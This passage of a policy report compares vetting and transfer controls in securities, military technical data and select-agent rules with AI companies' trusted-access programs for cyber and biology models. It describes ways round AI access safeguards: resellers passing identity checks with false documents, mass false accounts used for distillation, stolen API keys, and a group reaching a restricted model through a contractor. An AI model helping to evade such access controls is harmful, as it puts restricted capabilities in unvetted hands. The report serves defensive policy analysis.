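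The researchers then tried to improve the form. Tick boxes for each criterion cut the share who certified by about 5 percentage points. Also requiring people to type in supporting evidence, such as an income figure, brought the total reduction to about 19 points. Plainer wording, a 15-second delay and an extra page of risk warnings made no significant further difference. Renaming high-net-worth investors "no protection" investors made people slightly more likely to certify. Even with the best forms, at least 33% certified, twice the share who were eligible.

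Nobody checked the evidence participants typed in. The website rejected only entries that contradicted the claim, such as an income below the threshold, and some participants seem to have invented a number. When the researchers later asked about income, an average of 6.5% in the groups that had to type in evidence reported more than £72,000, compared with 2.5% in the survey group. Part of the improvement also came from people dropping out, because the researchers counted them as not certifying. About 23% dropped out when the form asked for evidence, compared with 7.5% on the standard form. Only pennies were at stake, so the exact rates may not apply to real investments, but real investors have more to gain from a false answer and often have a salesperson encouraging them.

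The FCA has given HM Treasury examples of firms that coached ordinary investors to give the right answers, hid the statement in a mass of detail or described the signature as a formality. The Treasury reports that at one firm that marketed unlisted securities, 71% of investors could not remember which category they had put themselves in, even though they had given up legal protections by signing.

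The collapse of London Capital & Finance (LCF) in January 2019 brought the problem to Parliament's attention. The company sold mini-bonds, which investors could not transfer to anyone else, and lent the money to other companies. By the time it collapsed, it had issued more than 16,700 bonds to 11,625 people, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023), and investors stood to lose about £237 million before any recoveries. LCF found many customers through comparison websites that looked independent and listed its bonds, some paying nearly 9%, above bank accounts paying around 2%. The High Court found that LCF relied on money from new investors to pay existing ones, as Nazir reports in *High Court rules London Capital & Finance operated as Ponzi scheme*.

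Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry that in LCF's case and others, people had coached vulnerable customers through the system "to tick that they are sophisticated." The Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021) called on the Treasury to re-evaluate the exemptions as a priority. The FCA censured LCF for misleading promotions, not for wrongly certified investors, so the case is evidence of how self-certification fails but little evidence of how often. LCF's sales agent earned a commission of about 25%, which gave it a financial incentive not to question investors' self-certifications.

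Rathi also told the committee that firms made heavier use of the exemptions after the FCA banned the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds. When a regulator closes the main route, people who want to get around the rules move to the weakest remaining check. AI companies should likewise expect applying for trusted access under false pretenses to become more attractive as the safeguards on public models improve.

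The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2022), a statutory body that represents consumers, wanted the government to abolish self-certification and make firms check outside sources such as credit reference agencies. The government kept self-certification, but since January 2024 the high-net-worth statement has included a space for investors to write in their approximate income or assets, much like the more effective forms in the experiment.

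### Reasonable belief and reasonable steps in US private offerings

A company that sells unregistered securities under Rule 506(b) must reasonably believe that its accredited investors are accredited. Usually the investor fills in a questionnaire, and the company or its broker reads it and follows up if an answer conflicts with something it already knows. This is close to self-certification, but the ban on advertising makes it somewhat safer than the British version. Unlike a website that signs up strangers, the seller usually has an existing relationship with the investor, so it has something to compare the answers with.

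Rule 506(c) dates from 2013, after Congress told the SEC to allow advertising as long as sellers verified their buyers. A ticked box is not enough by itself to count as the "reasonable steps to verify" that the rule requires. How much the company has to do depends on the circumstances, but the SEC lists several methods that it accepts for individuals:

- **Income:** the investor supplies tax forms for the past two years and states in writing that they expect to earn enough this year.
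- **Net worth:** the investor supplies recent bank, brokerage or similar statements, and the company obtains a credit report to look for debts. The investor also confirms in writing that they have disclosed all their liabilities.
- **Professional confirmation:** a broker, registered investment adviser, lawyer or accountant confirms in writing that they have verified the investor's status within the past three months.

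Companies that sell verification letters typically charge about $100, which is little compared with most private investments. The bigger obstacle is that investors dislike giving tax returns to a company they may not invest in. Most of the market has stayed with the weaker check under Rule 506(b). Companies raised about $1.5 trillion under that rule in 2019 and $66 billion under Rule 506(c), according to the SEC. Verification explains only part of that gap, because many companies don't need the advertising that Rule 506(c) allows.

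In March 2025 the SEC's staff made Rule 506(c) easier to use by agreeing, in a letter to the law firm Latham & Watkins, that a high minimum investment can serve as verification that an investor is accredited. The minimum is $200,000 for an individual and generally $1 million for an organization. The investor must also state in writing that they are accredited and that no third party is financing the minimum specifically for this investment. The company must have no actual knowledge that either statement is false.

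The letter rests on the assumption that few people can commit $200,000 to a single private investment unless they are accredited. That assumption will sometimes be wrong. A retired couple with $900,000 in savings and a modest pension could afford the investment without being accredited, and would be putting more than a fifth of their savings into one risky asset. The written statement is meant to exclude them, so the process again depends on self-certification, though the investor now has to back the claim with money.

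A large payment is reasonable evidence of wealth, though not of intent. Tax returns and bank statements are harder to fake than a ticked box. A dishonest applicant can still alter them, but that is a more deliberate fraud and leaves a document behind. The seller also has a reason to check properly, because it can lose its exemption if it doesn't.

### Certifying firms for military technical data

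The US Defense Department holds many unclassified but export-controlled drawings and specifications. A manufacturer may need them to bid for a contract to make a spare part. Since 1985 the United States and Canada have run the Joint Certification Program, which decides which firms in the two countries may receive such data. Certification applies to the firm, so the government does not have to vet each engineer who opens a drawing.

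The applicant submits DD Form 2345, the Militarily Critical Technical Data Agreement, which identifies the business, describes the work that requires the data and names a custodian who will receive it. The applicant certifies that the custodian is a citizen or permanent resident of the United States or Canada, and agrees to follow export-control law and keep the data from ineligible people. It also attaches evidence that it is legally established, such as incorporation papers or a business license.

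The Joint Certification Office, part of the Defense Logistics Agency, examines the application. Certification is free and lasts five years. A certified firm still has no automatic right to any drawing, because the office that controls the data decides whether to release it for the stated purpose. The program checks general eligibility separately from the need for a particular document, so a certificate is less useful to someone who obtained it dishonestly.

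Checking company papers is a weak test because they show only that a company exists, and anyone can set one up cheaply. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested a different Defense Logistics Agency program, which gives surplus military equipment to law enforcement. GAO investigators invented a federal agency, applied on its behalf and obtained more than 100 items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles. Officials dealt with the fictitious agency by phone and email and did not verify it in person.

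A registered company with a real owner can also be a front. In 2024 Yuksel Senbol, who ran a Florida company, pleaded guilty over a scheme to sell parts to the US military. She and her partners had presented the company as a qualified manufacturer, but the parts came from Turkey. She had signed agreements to protect export-controlled drawings, then let a partner in Turkey operate her computer remotely to get them. A check of her identity and the company's registration would have found nothing false, but an inspector who asked to see the factory would have learned more.

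### The FBI security risk assessment

The check on people who work with select agents starts when a laboratory's Responsible Official requests access for a named person. The applicant completes an FBI form about their identity and history and supplies fingerprints. An FBI unit, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases for anything that would make the applicant a restricted person. It reports the result to the CDC or the USDA, which decides whether to grant access.

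The process usually takes several weeks, and the main burden on the laboratory is that the scientist can't start work until it is finished. Approval lasts no more than three years, and then the person must be checked again. Anyone the government turns down can appeal. The people who own or control a private laboratory must also pass, so a restricted person can't get around the rule by buying the business.

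A fingerprint check is much harder to cheat than a document check. A person with a felony conviction can apply under a new name, but the FBI can match their prints to the old record. The government also runs the search itself, using databases that a private company cannot see. But these databases contain only what some authority has recorded, so they may hold little about a scientist who arrived from abroad last year.

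The FBI turns down few people; in the program's early years, it found well under 1% of those it screened to be restricted. Laboratories choose their staff carefully, and people who know they would fail have little reason to apply, so the low rate does not show that the check is useless. But almost all of the screening effort goes into confirming that scientists are eligible.

Ivins, the Army scientist in the anthrax case, kept working with dangerous pathogens for years after these assessments began. The Army withdrew his access in November 2007, after the criminal investigation began to focus on him. For the most dangerous agents, institutions must now also assess a person's suitability before and during access, because a records search can't show how someone behaves at work.

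### Identity and evidence checks for AI models

AI companies combine these methods. An individual who applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program needs a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driver's license, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. An organization also provides its legal name, address and business registration number, according to Anthropic. An owner or administrator of the organization's account must submit the application and describe the team's security work.

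A selfie makes it harder to apply with a stolen passport, because the applicant's face should match the photo. It adds nothing about whether the person's employer really tests computer systems. For Red Team Access, which permits authorized attacks, Anthropic therefore asks for further evidence that depends on the type of applicant:

| Applicant | Evidence about the organization | Evidence about the testing work |
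|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Cybersecurity section of an annual report, a recognized security certificate or audit report, or a paid bug-bounty program at least a year old; name, leader and approximate size of the team | Confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; plus certified testers, published work or a redacted test report |
| Security firm | One item in the firm's own name: a testing accreditation, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, the right to assign official vulnerability numbers, or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams | The same item serves for both |
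| Smaller firm with none of those items | Registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services | Two testers with offensive-security certifications; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year |
| Government team | Name, leader and approximate size of the team | Same as for an in-house team |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, through a public registry or the website of the body that issued a certificate. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These requirements would make the GAO's trick with the fictitious agency harder. An impostor can register a company in a day, but would have to steal a record in a registry someone else maintains, or build one over time. Redacted reports are weaker evidence because the applicant writes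 them and the redactions remove the details Anthropic would need to check them.

Some of the process is still self-certification. An organization that applies for Red Team Access attests that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices, limits outbound network connections and uses login methods that resist phishing. Anthropic can enforce a few technical requirements itself. For instance, a workspace on its developer platform stays inactive until it has the settings the program requires. But Anthropic cannot tell from its servers whether an employer ran a background check or what the check found.

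Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access, the lowest tier, within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. An organization that qualifies for a lower tier can use that tier while it waits for a decision on a higher one. Unsuccessful applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This is fair to a legitimate firm that forgot a document, but it also gives a dishonest applicant several attempts to find out what works.

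The third tier, Specialized Access, has no target time for decisions, and joint review with the US government slows them. The government could provide things a private company lacks, such as criminal records, intelligence about front companies and contacts at the agencies that oversee a power grid. Joint review is practical for this tier because few organizations need it. Reviewing every freelance bug hunter this way would take far longer than two days.

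OpenAI puts more emphasis on securing the account. According to OpenAI, individuals who want its Daybreak cybersecurity access must have an eligible paid plan, turn on Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key before they can start identity verification. Organizations go through a separate process. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an outside company, Persona, runs the individual verification. The verification includes a government ID and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which originated in banking and cover a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device.

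The ID check connects an account to a person when they apply, while the security key makes it harder for a criminal to take over the account of someone who passed honestly. Taking over such an account may be easier than getting through verification. If an individual turns off the required security, OpenAI withdraws their approval and they must verify their identity again.

In June 2026, OpenAI said it also weighed factors including the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. For its biology program, the person who applies must also prove their authority to act for the organization, which guards against an employee using a university's good name without its knowledge. OpenAI treats a false statement in the application as a material breach of contract, and the organization must report any changes to its answers.

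A passport also shows nationality, which AI companies had little reason to check across their ordinary users before the export-control order of June 2026.

### False identities

OpenAI has disclosed a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue, its lower cyber tier, and told those users to reapply. It did not say that anyone had gained access under a false identity.

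People using false identities have passed similar checks elsewhere. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a US security-training company, revealed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. He had used an American's stolen identity and a photo altered with AI. He passed a background check and four video interviews in which he appeared to match the photo. KnowBe4 caught him when his new work laptop began loading malware, and reported no loss of data.

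In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Many of the employers had more contact with the workers than an AI company has with an applicant, and some spoke to them on video every week.

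The KnowBe4 applicant passed the background check because he used the stolen identity of an American with a clean record. The company could have caught him by comparing his fingerprints with that American's, but private employers rarely have such prints. They can ask for a live selfie instead, which is cheaper but becomes less reliable as tools for faking faces improve.

### What a check can do when few applicants are malicious

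Even an accurate check mostly turns away legitimate applicants if malicious ones are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50,000 people apply for access and 50 of them are malicious. The check rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 4% of the rest:

| | Applicants | Turned away | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 49,950 | 1,998 | 47,952 |
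| Total | 50,000 | 2,038 | 47,962 |

The check reduces the malicious share from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 4,800 users. But only about 2% of the 2,038 people it turns away are malicious, so a rejection is very weak evidence against any particular person. A company should not treat them all as suspected criminals, and it should give them a way to supply better evidence. This is a point in favor of Anthropic's policy on reapplying.

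A second check with the same error rates would catch eight of the remaining ten malicious applicants and reject another 1,918 legitimate ones. That is about 240 legitimate applicants rejected for every malicious one caught, compared with about 50 for the first check. These figures assume that the two checks fail independently. A spy with a stolen passport and a convincing front company might pass both for the same reasons, and the second check would then reject nearly as many legitimate applicants while catching almost no malicious ones.

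Whether ten malicious users are acceptable depends on what the model helps them do. If it helps each of them find ordinary software flaws a little faster, the benefit to 47,952 defenders probably outweighs the harm. If it could help one of them make a pandemic virus, no plausible improvement in the identity check would make the program safe.

The 80% in the example is probably too high for an identity check alone. A passport shows who someone is and a company registration shows whom they claim to represent, but neither shows what they plan to do. An employee who becomes angry with their employer, or who decides to sell their access, can pass every identity check without lying.

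Identity checks are more useful for deterrence. Someone who has shown a company their passport and face knows that the police could trace an attack to them, so many opportunists will not apply. The effect is strongest on people with a career, a professional license or a job to lose. It is much weaker on a foreign intelligence officer whose government will protect them, or on a criminal who uses somebody else's name.

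Identity checks also help establish who was responsible after something goes wrong. If an AI company finds that an account has been used to write ransomware, a verified name gives investigators a lead and lets the company warn the user's employer. It also makes a ban more effective, because a banned user can create a new email address in a minute but needs another person's documents to verify again. In the anthrax case, DNA evidence led investigators to a flask in Ivins's charge, and laboratory records helped them narrow down who could have used it. But attribution depends on records of what each user did as well as who they are, and if the identity was stolen, those records will first lead investigators to the victim.

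## How access is kept from passing to others

An approved recipient can still pass the controlled item to someone who was not approved, so all three older regimes restrict this onward transfer. How well the restrictions work depends mostly on what is being controlled. A share is an entry in a register, and whoever keeps the register can refuse to record a transfer. A vial of bacteria has to be physically moved, but anyone with a trace of it can grow more. A technical drawing can be copied in seconds, and its owner may never find out.

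### Restricted shares and the register of owners

Limiting who can buy shares in a private offering would achieve little if accredited investors could immediately resell them to the public. US rules therefore treat these shares as "restricted securities," which the buyer cannot resell to the public without registering the sale or finding an exemption that covers it. Regulation D also requires the company to take reasonable care that buyers are not acquiring the shares to resell them to the public. It can do this by asking whether they are buying for themselves, telling them in writing that they can't freely resell, and putting a notice of the restriction, called a legend, on the shares.

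The legend is enforced by the transfer agent, a firm that keeps the official list of a company's shareholders. An owner who wants to sell to the public must first get the legend removed, which usually requires the company's consent and a lawyer's letter explaining why the sale is legal. If the owner sells privately without telling the agent, the buyer does not appear on the list and may be unable to vote, collect dividends or resell.

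Rule 144, which the SEC adopted in 1972, sets out when shareholders can sell to the public without registration. The buyer must hold the shares for at least six months if the company files regular reports with the SEC, and for a year if it doesn't. After a year, a buyer with no control over the company can sell freely. Directors and others who control it still face limits. For listed shares, the most they can sell in any three months is 1% of the class or its average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater.

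The waiting period tests why someone bought an investment. A buyer who carries the risk for six months probably did not buy it just to resell it. The SEC cut the minimum from two years to one in 1997, and to six months in 2008. Holders who want to sell sooner can often sell to another eligible buyer, such as a large institution, so the rules delay sales to the public without preventing all resale.

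The system is weakest where the transfer agent relies on other people's statements. In 2012 the SEC accused a Florida lawyer of issuing opinion letters in his niece's name after the operator of a market for small companies' shares had banned him. An owner can also pass on the financial benefit of a share without changing the register. A fund, for example, can hold shares in a private company and sell interests in itself. In August 2025 OpenAI warned investors about unauthorized offers of exposure to its shares, including through such funds, and said it would not recognize sales that broke its transfer restrictions.

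### Moving a select agent between laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program approves transfers one at a time. The sending and receiving laboratories complete APHIS/CDC Form 2, and the sender can't ship until the CDC or USDA authorizes the transfer. The agency checks that the recipient is registered for the agent being sent. An authorization normally lasts 30 days. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days, and must alert the agency immediately if a package is damaged or is more than 48 hours late.

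The government knows where each shipment of select agents started, where it was going and whether it arrived. CDC staff reviewed the select-agent program's records for 2004 to 2010 and found one confirmed loss in transit among 3,412 approved shipments.

Between shipments, the laboratory must keep an inventory that records the strain, the number of vials, their location, and who removed or returned them. If something goes missing or escapes containment, the laboratory must notify the government at once and file Form 3 within seven days. The CDC review counted 727 reports of theft, loss or release over the seven years and confirmed no thefts. In recent years laboratories have typically reported well over a hundred releases a year, far fewer losses and almost no thefts. A "release" can be as minor as a torn glove that might have exposed a worker, and many apparent losses turn out to be mistakes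 in the records.

Vial counts are better at detecting missing packages than theft by insiders. A scientist can take a tiny sample from a vial and grow it elsewhere without changing the count, which is one reason the rules also restrict who can enter the storage area.

Approved scientists sometimes transfer samples without the required paperwork. In January 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials missing, and the FBI began a large investigation. He later said he had destroyed them by accident. The investigation also found that he had sent plague samples to Tanzania by courier without the required permit, and a jury convicted him of charges that included that shipment. Butler was a respected expert working with colleagues abroad, and nobody suggested that he wanted to hurt anyone. Transfer rules still have to cover people like him, because the government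 can't judge a recipient it doesn't know about.

### Live anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground

The program's best-known transfer failure was caused by the material sent, not by who received it. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax bacteria from a sample that should have been dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that used gamma radiation to kill anthrax spores and sent them out for research, such as testing detectors.

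The GAO later found that Dugway had mistakenly sent 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world between 2004 and 2015. A Defense Department review found live spores in 17 of the 33 supposedly inactivated batches still in Dugway's stock. Staff had tested for surviving spores, but they examined only a small part of each batch, so the tests could easily miss a few. No recipient is known to have fallen ill.

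The select-agent rules do not cover dead anthrax, so when a laboratory shipped live spores it believed were dead, nobody filed a Form 2 (the transfer request) or checked whether the recipients could handle live spores. Better background checks would have made no difference. The GAO identified 21 cases of incomplete inactivation of dangerous pathogens from 2003 to 2015, only ten of which the select-agent program had known about. Rules that took effect in 2017 require laboratories to validate their inactivation methods and keep a certificate for each inactivated batch.

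AI companies make a similar judgment when they decide that a product or an answer is safe enough to release from a restricted setting. If they are wrong, it will reach customers who have not passed the checks for the dangerous version.

### Technical data that anyone can copy

Export controls still apply to technical data after the first transfer. If the State Department approves the export of a valve design to a German company, that company needs further approval before it can send the design to an Italian subcontractor or use it for a different purpose. The Export Administration Regulations also control re-exports, though many of these need no license. The original exporter must usually state the restriction in its contracts or shipping documents, so that the recipient can't claim not to have known about it.

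Inside a company or university, the main tool is a technology control plan, a written set of rules for keeping controlled information from unauthorized people. The government requires one in some cases, such as at certain foreign-owned defense contractors, and many other organizations adopt one voluntarily. A typical plan lists who can see the data, specifies that it be kept in locked rooms and restricted folders, and requires staff to sign a statement that they understand the rules. It also covers what happens when someone leaves the project.

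A plan like this can fail if people work closely together. J. Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, worked on an Air Force project to use plasma to control drones. An American student was supposed to handle the controlled data while a Chinese student worked on other parts, but the Chinese student got access to it. Roth also took project documents on a trip to China. University officials had warned him about export controls, and a jury convicted him in 2008.

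Employees can also deliberately evade monitoring. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged that he had copied information into a notes app, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, and that a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building while the engineer was in China. Google still had all of its files, so nothing was missing that might have alerted anyone.

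Sending or storing unclassified technical data abroad does not count as an export under US rules if the data stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient (15 CFR 734.18 in the EAR and 22 CFR 120.54 in ITAR). The encryption must meet US government standards or be at least comparably strong, and nobody in between, including the cloud company, can have the means to decrypt the data. The sender also can't deliberately store it in Russia or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American engineer can keep an encrypted drawing on a server in Ireland without a license, but giving an Irish colleague the key can count as an export of the drawing.

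These rules control the key instead of the file's location. But the protection ends when an authorized person opens the drawing, because that person can photograph or remember it. Technical data also has no equivalent of the Form 3 count, because many people who lose control of information never find out. The regime therefore relies heavily on deterring people with the prospect of prison if they are caught passing the data on.

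### What can leak from an AI model

A restricted AI model's capabilities can reach unapproved people in three ways, and a protection against one may not prevent another. Someone could steal the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), use the model through an approved customer's account, or obtain its outputs, such as a program that exploits a software flaw.

Stolen weights would be the most serious loss. A thief with enough computing power could run the model indefinitely, and could remove its safeguards or train it further without the developer seeing anything. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives vetted users the weights of its restricted models. Users send requests to a hosted copy, so the company can refuse the next request from a user it no longer trusts. Laboratories and exporters cannot take back what they have already handed over. Hosting loses this advantage if the developer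 publishes the weights, since it can't withdraw an open-weight model. (Whether hosted use counts as an export under US law is a separate question.)

A company that hosts its model has good control over future use but very little control over outputs the model has already produced, which are more like technical drawings. After a vetted user saves an exploit to a laptop, for example, Anthropic can close the account but can't delete the exploit.

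*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls for data that could help an AI model learn to design more dangerous viruses. It recommends hosting the most sensitive data in secure research environments, where approved scientists can run their code on the data but take away only results that have passed a risk check. A scientist who trained a model on highly hazardous data there could not remove the weights.

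For data that does leave, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hidden watermarks to help trace leaks to their source, and limits on how much a user can download in a given period. They acknowledge that watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that a watermark is only useful if an enemy can't plant it to frame someone else. An AI company that wanted to watermark its answers to vetted users would face the same difficulties.

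### Seats, keys and passkeys

Anthropic says an organization can give access only to people from the team it named in its application, and it tells companies that use outside testers to have the testing firm apply for itself. Each organization is limited to 75 users for Red Team Access or 25 for Specialized Access. Every administrator of its account in Anthropic's developer console counts toward the limit, even those who do no security work. If the organization goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within it.

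A cap on seats reduces the number of people who could leak something or lose control of their account. It does little to limit the volume of outputs, because one person can use automated agents to produce thousands a day. It also can't stop two colleagues from sharing a login, so the companies need some assurance that the person using a seat is the one they approved.

API keys make it hard to keep access from passing to others, because a key works for whoever holds it. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model without anyone logging in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic reports that the cyber operations it found involved its generally available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that none involved Fable or Mythos. If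 the stolen key had expired after seven days, the thieves would have lost access within a week, unless they could also steal its replacement.

API keys for Defense Access in Anthropic's console must expire within seven days. That tier will stop accepting API keys on December 15, 2026, and the two higher tiers already require customers to turn them off. Anthropic recommends that the customer's software instead prove its identity and receive a temporary credential. This leaves less for a thief to steal, although an attacker who takes over the customer's servers could still send requests from them.

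For people, the best protection is a login credential that they can't copy or type into a fake website. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, which stores such a credential, called a passkey. Since September 1, 2026, members without one have had only ordinary ChatGPT access, according to Biometric Update. The secret part of the passkey stays on the device, so a remote criminal can't trick the user into revealing it. A dishonest member could still lend the device to a friend or use the model on the friend's behalf.

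### Serving customers with a restricted model

A vetted security firm might pass on access by connecting Mythos to a chatbot and selling the product to anyone who paid. The customers would get many of the capabilities that Anthropic had restricted, and the firm would in effect decide who received them. Securities law deals with a similar problem when an investor buys private shares to resell them to the public.

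The separate approval that Anthropic requires for customer work covers only one service or product at a time. Serving customers without it breaks the program's terms and can lead to removal. The company distinguishes three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who instructs the model | What the customer gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The firm's own staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
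| Constrained product | The product; customers can't direct the model | Results for defensive work, without the model's raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access; Anthropic must be able to retain data |
| Unconstrained product | Customers may be able to write their own requests | Potentially the model's own answers | Not yet available |

When a firm tests a bank's website as a managed service, its testers use the model and the bank receives their report. The bank's employees can't change the target or ask the model to attack a competitor. If the firm instead gave the bank a login to an unconstrained product, it would have to rely on the model's remaining safeguards and on the good behavior of every employee with the password.

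A managed service still gives the customer some outputs. A report that explains how to break into a website is useful to anyone who obtains it before the owner fixes the flaw. This has always been true of security testing, though a more capable model may find more flaws to put in the report. Requiring staff to review the work helps only if they consider what the customer needs to receive.

### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

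Access to Claude Mythos Preview appears to have leaked through a contractor within days of the model's limited release in April 2026. Bloomberg reported that a small group outside the program had been using the model. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined this person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's practices. The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story appeared.

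Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a third-party vendor's environment. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had no evidence that the incident extended beyond the vendor's system. The evidence is a detailed press report and a confirmed investigation, which is weaker than a published finding about what happened. Anthropic's September account of misuse describes no cyberattack involving a Mythos-class model, which is consistent with the claim that the group did no harm.

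If the report is right, the checks on Glasswing participants could not have stopped the group, because it did not get in through a participant. An AI company also has contractors, cloud providers and employees with access to the model, and they need restrictions at least as strict as those on customers. The select-agent program requires approval for everyone with access to the material, including laboratory cleaners and maintenance workers who enter the area unescorted.

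### Distillation through false accounts

The largest known leaks from AI models involve distillation by competitors, who collect a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, explains that they can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask. Distillation also has many legitimate uses. AI companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and some sell tools that help customers do the same.

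Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Together they used about 24,000 false accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They wanted Claude's skills, such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

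In June Anthropic told two US senators about a bigger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Euronext reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 false accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily use Claude that much, though use probably varied a lot between the accounts. A per-account limit low enough to stop such a campaign would therefore annoy many ordinary customers.

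The total may be much higher. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of Anthropic's September disclosures, reports 151 million exchanges in a single Alibaba operation. It also mentions companies buying transcripts of other users' conversations with Claude from resellers. Checks on new accounts can't prevent this, because the original user may have been genuine.

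The false accounts often come from a commercial market that also serves ordinary users. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who take payment in yuan and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. Lawfare reports that their customers include students, professors and hobbyists, and that resellers get past identity checks with false documents or by recruiting real people to complete the checks. Anthropic found one network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When the company banned an account, another replaced it.

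Companies can look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronized timing and thousands of variations on the same request. Anthropic identified DeepSeek's campaign partly from such patterns and traced some of the accounts to specific researchers. It also tightened verification for university accounts, start-ups and security research programs, which it said were most often exploited to create false accounts. Trusted-access programs are therefore a target for distillers as well as hackers, and need to be careful with applicants whose stated purpose would plausibly explain heavy use.

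Most of the known distillation campaigns copied general skills from widely available models, not the restricted cyber and biology capabilities that the safeguards on Anthropic's public Fable models are meant to protect. But hacking depends heavily on coding skill, and a company that trains on Claude's answers has no obligation to copy its safeguards. Distillation could therefore help produce a model with similar hacking capabilities and no access program, even if the distiller never obtained a restricted answer. Vetted users' outputs would be even more valuable to a distiller, which makes the ban on unconstrained products important.

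### The US advisory and the Chinese reply

The US government made its most detailed accusation of distillation on September 8, 2026, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The alleged routes included resellers, cloud platforms, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers.

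Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with safeguards against distillation, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. If the agencies are right, Moonshot got useful data within a few weeks despite the safeguards.

In July, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). After the September advisory, it called the claims groundless and without legal basis (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures (KLKN-TV, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*).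 None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the US agencies agree that the technique can be legitimate. They object to false accounts, evasion of regional bans and breach of contract, and Anthropic describes fairly specific technical evidence of these. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its account and the agencies' are not fully independent, because the agencies drew partly on disclosures by the AI industry. The evidence against the Chinese government is weaker. The agencies wrote that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction.

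Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the distillers gained. The distillers have capable researchers of their own, and the number of exchanges does not show how much each one improved the new model. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities built this way may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation. A company that had already trained its model would keep what it had learned, but might struggle to match the next generation of models.

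According to Osmonbekov (2026), US export law currently offers limited help because its controls do not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. The agencies instead recommended that AI companies improve detection, share information with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. An altered answer might contain less reasoning, for instance. The company would not tell the account holder about the change, because the distiller could then switch to another account.

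Secretly altering answers is risky in trusted-access programs. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing. A security team that scans thousands of files with similar requests could look like it is trying to distill the model, and a weaker answer might cause it to miss a serious flaw. AI companies know their vetted customers and can call them, so they have little excuse for secretly degrading their answers.

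## Supervision after access is granted

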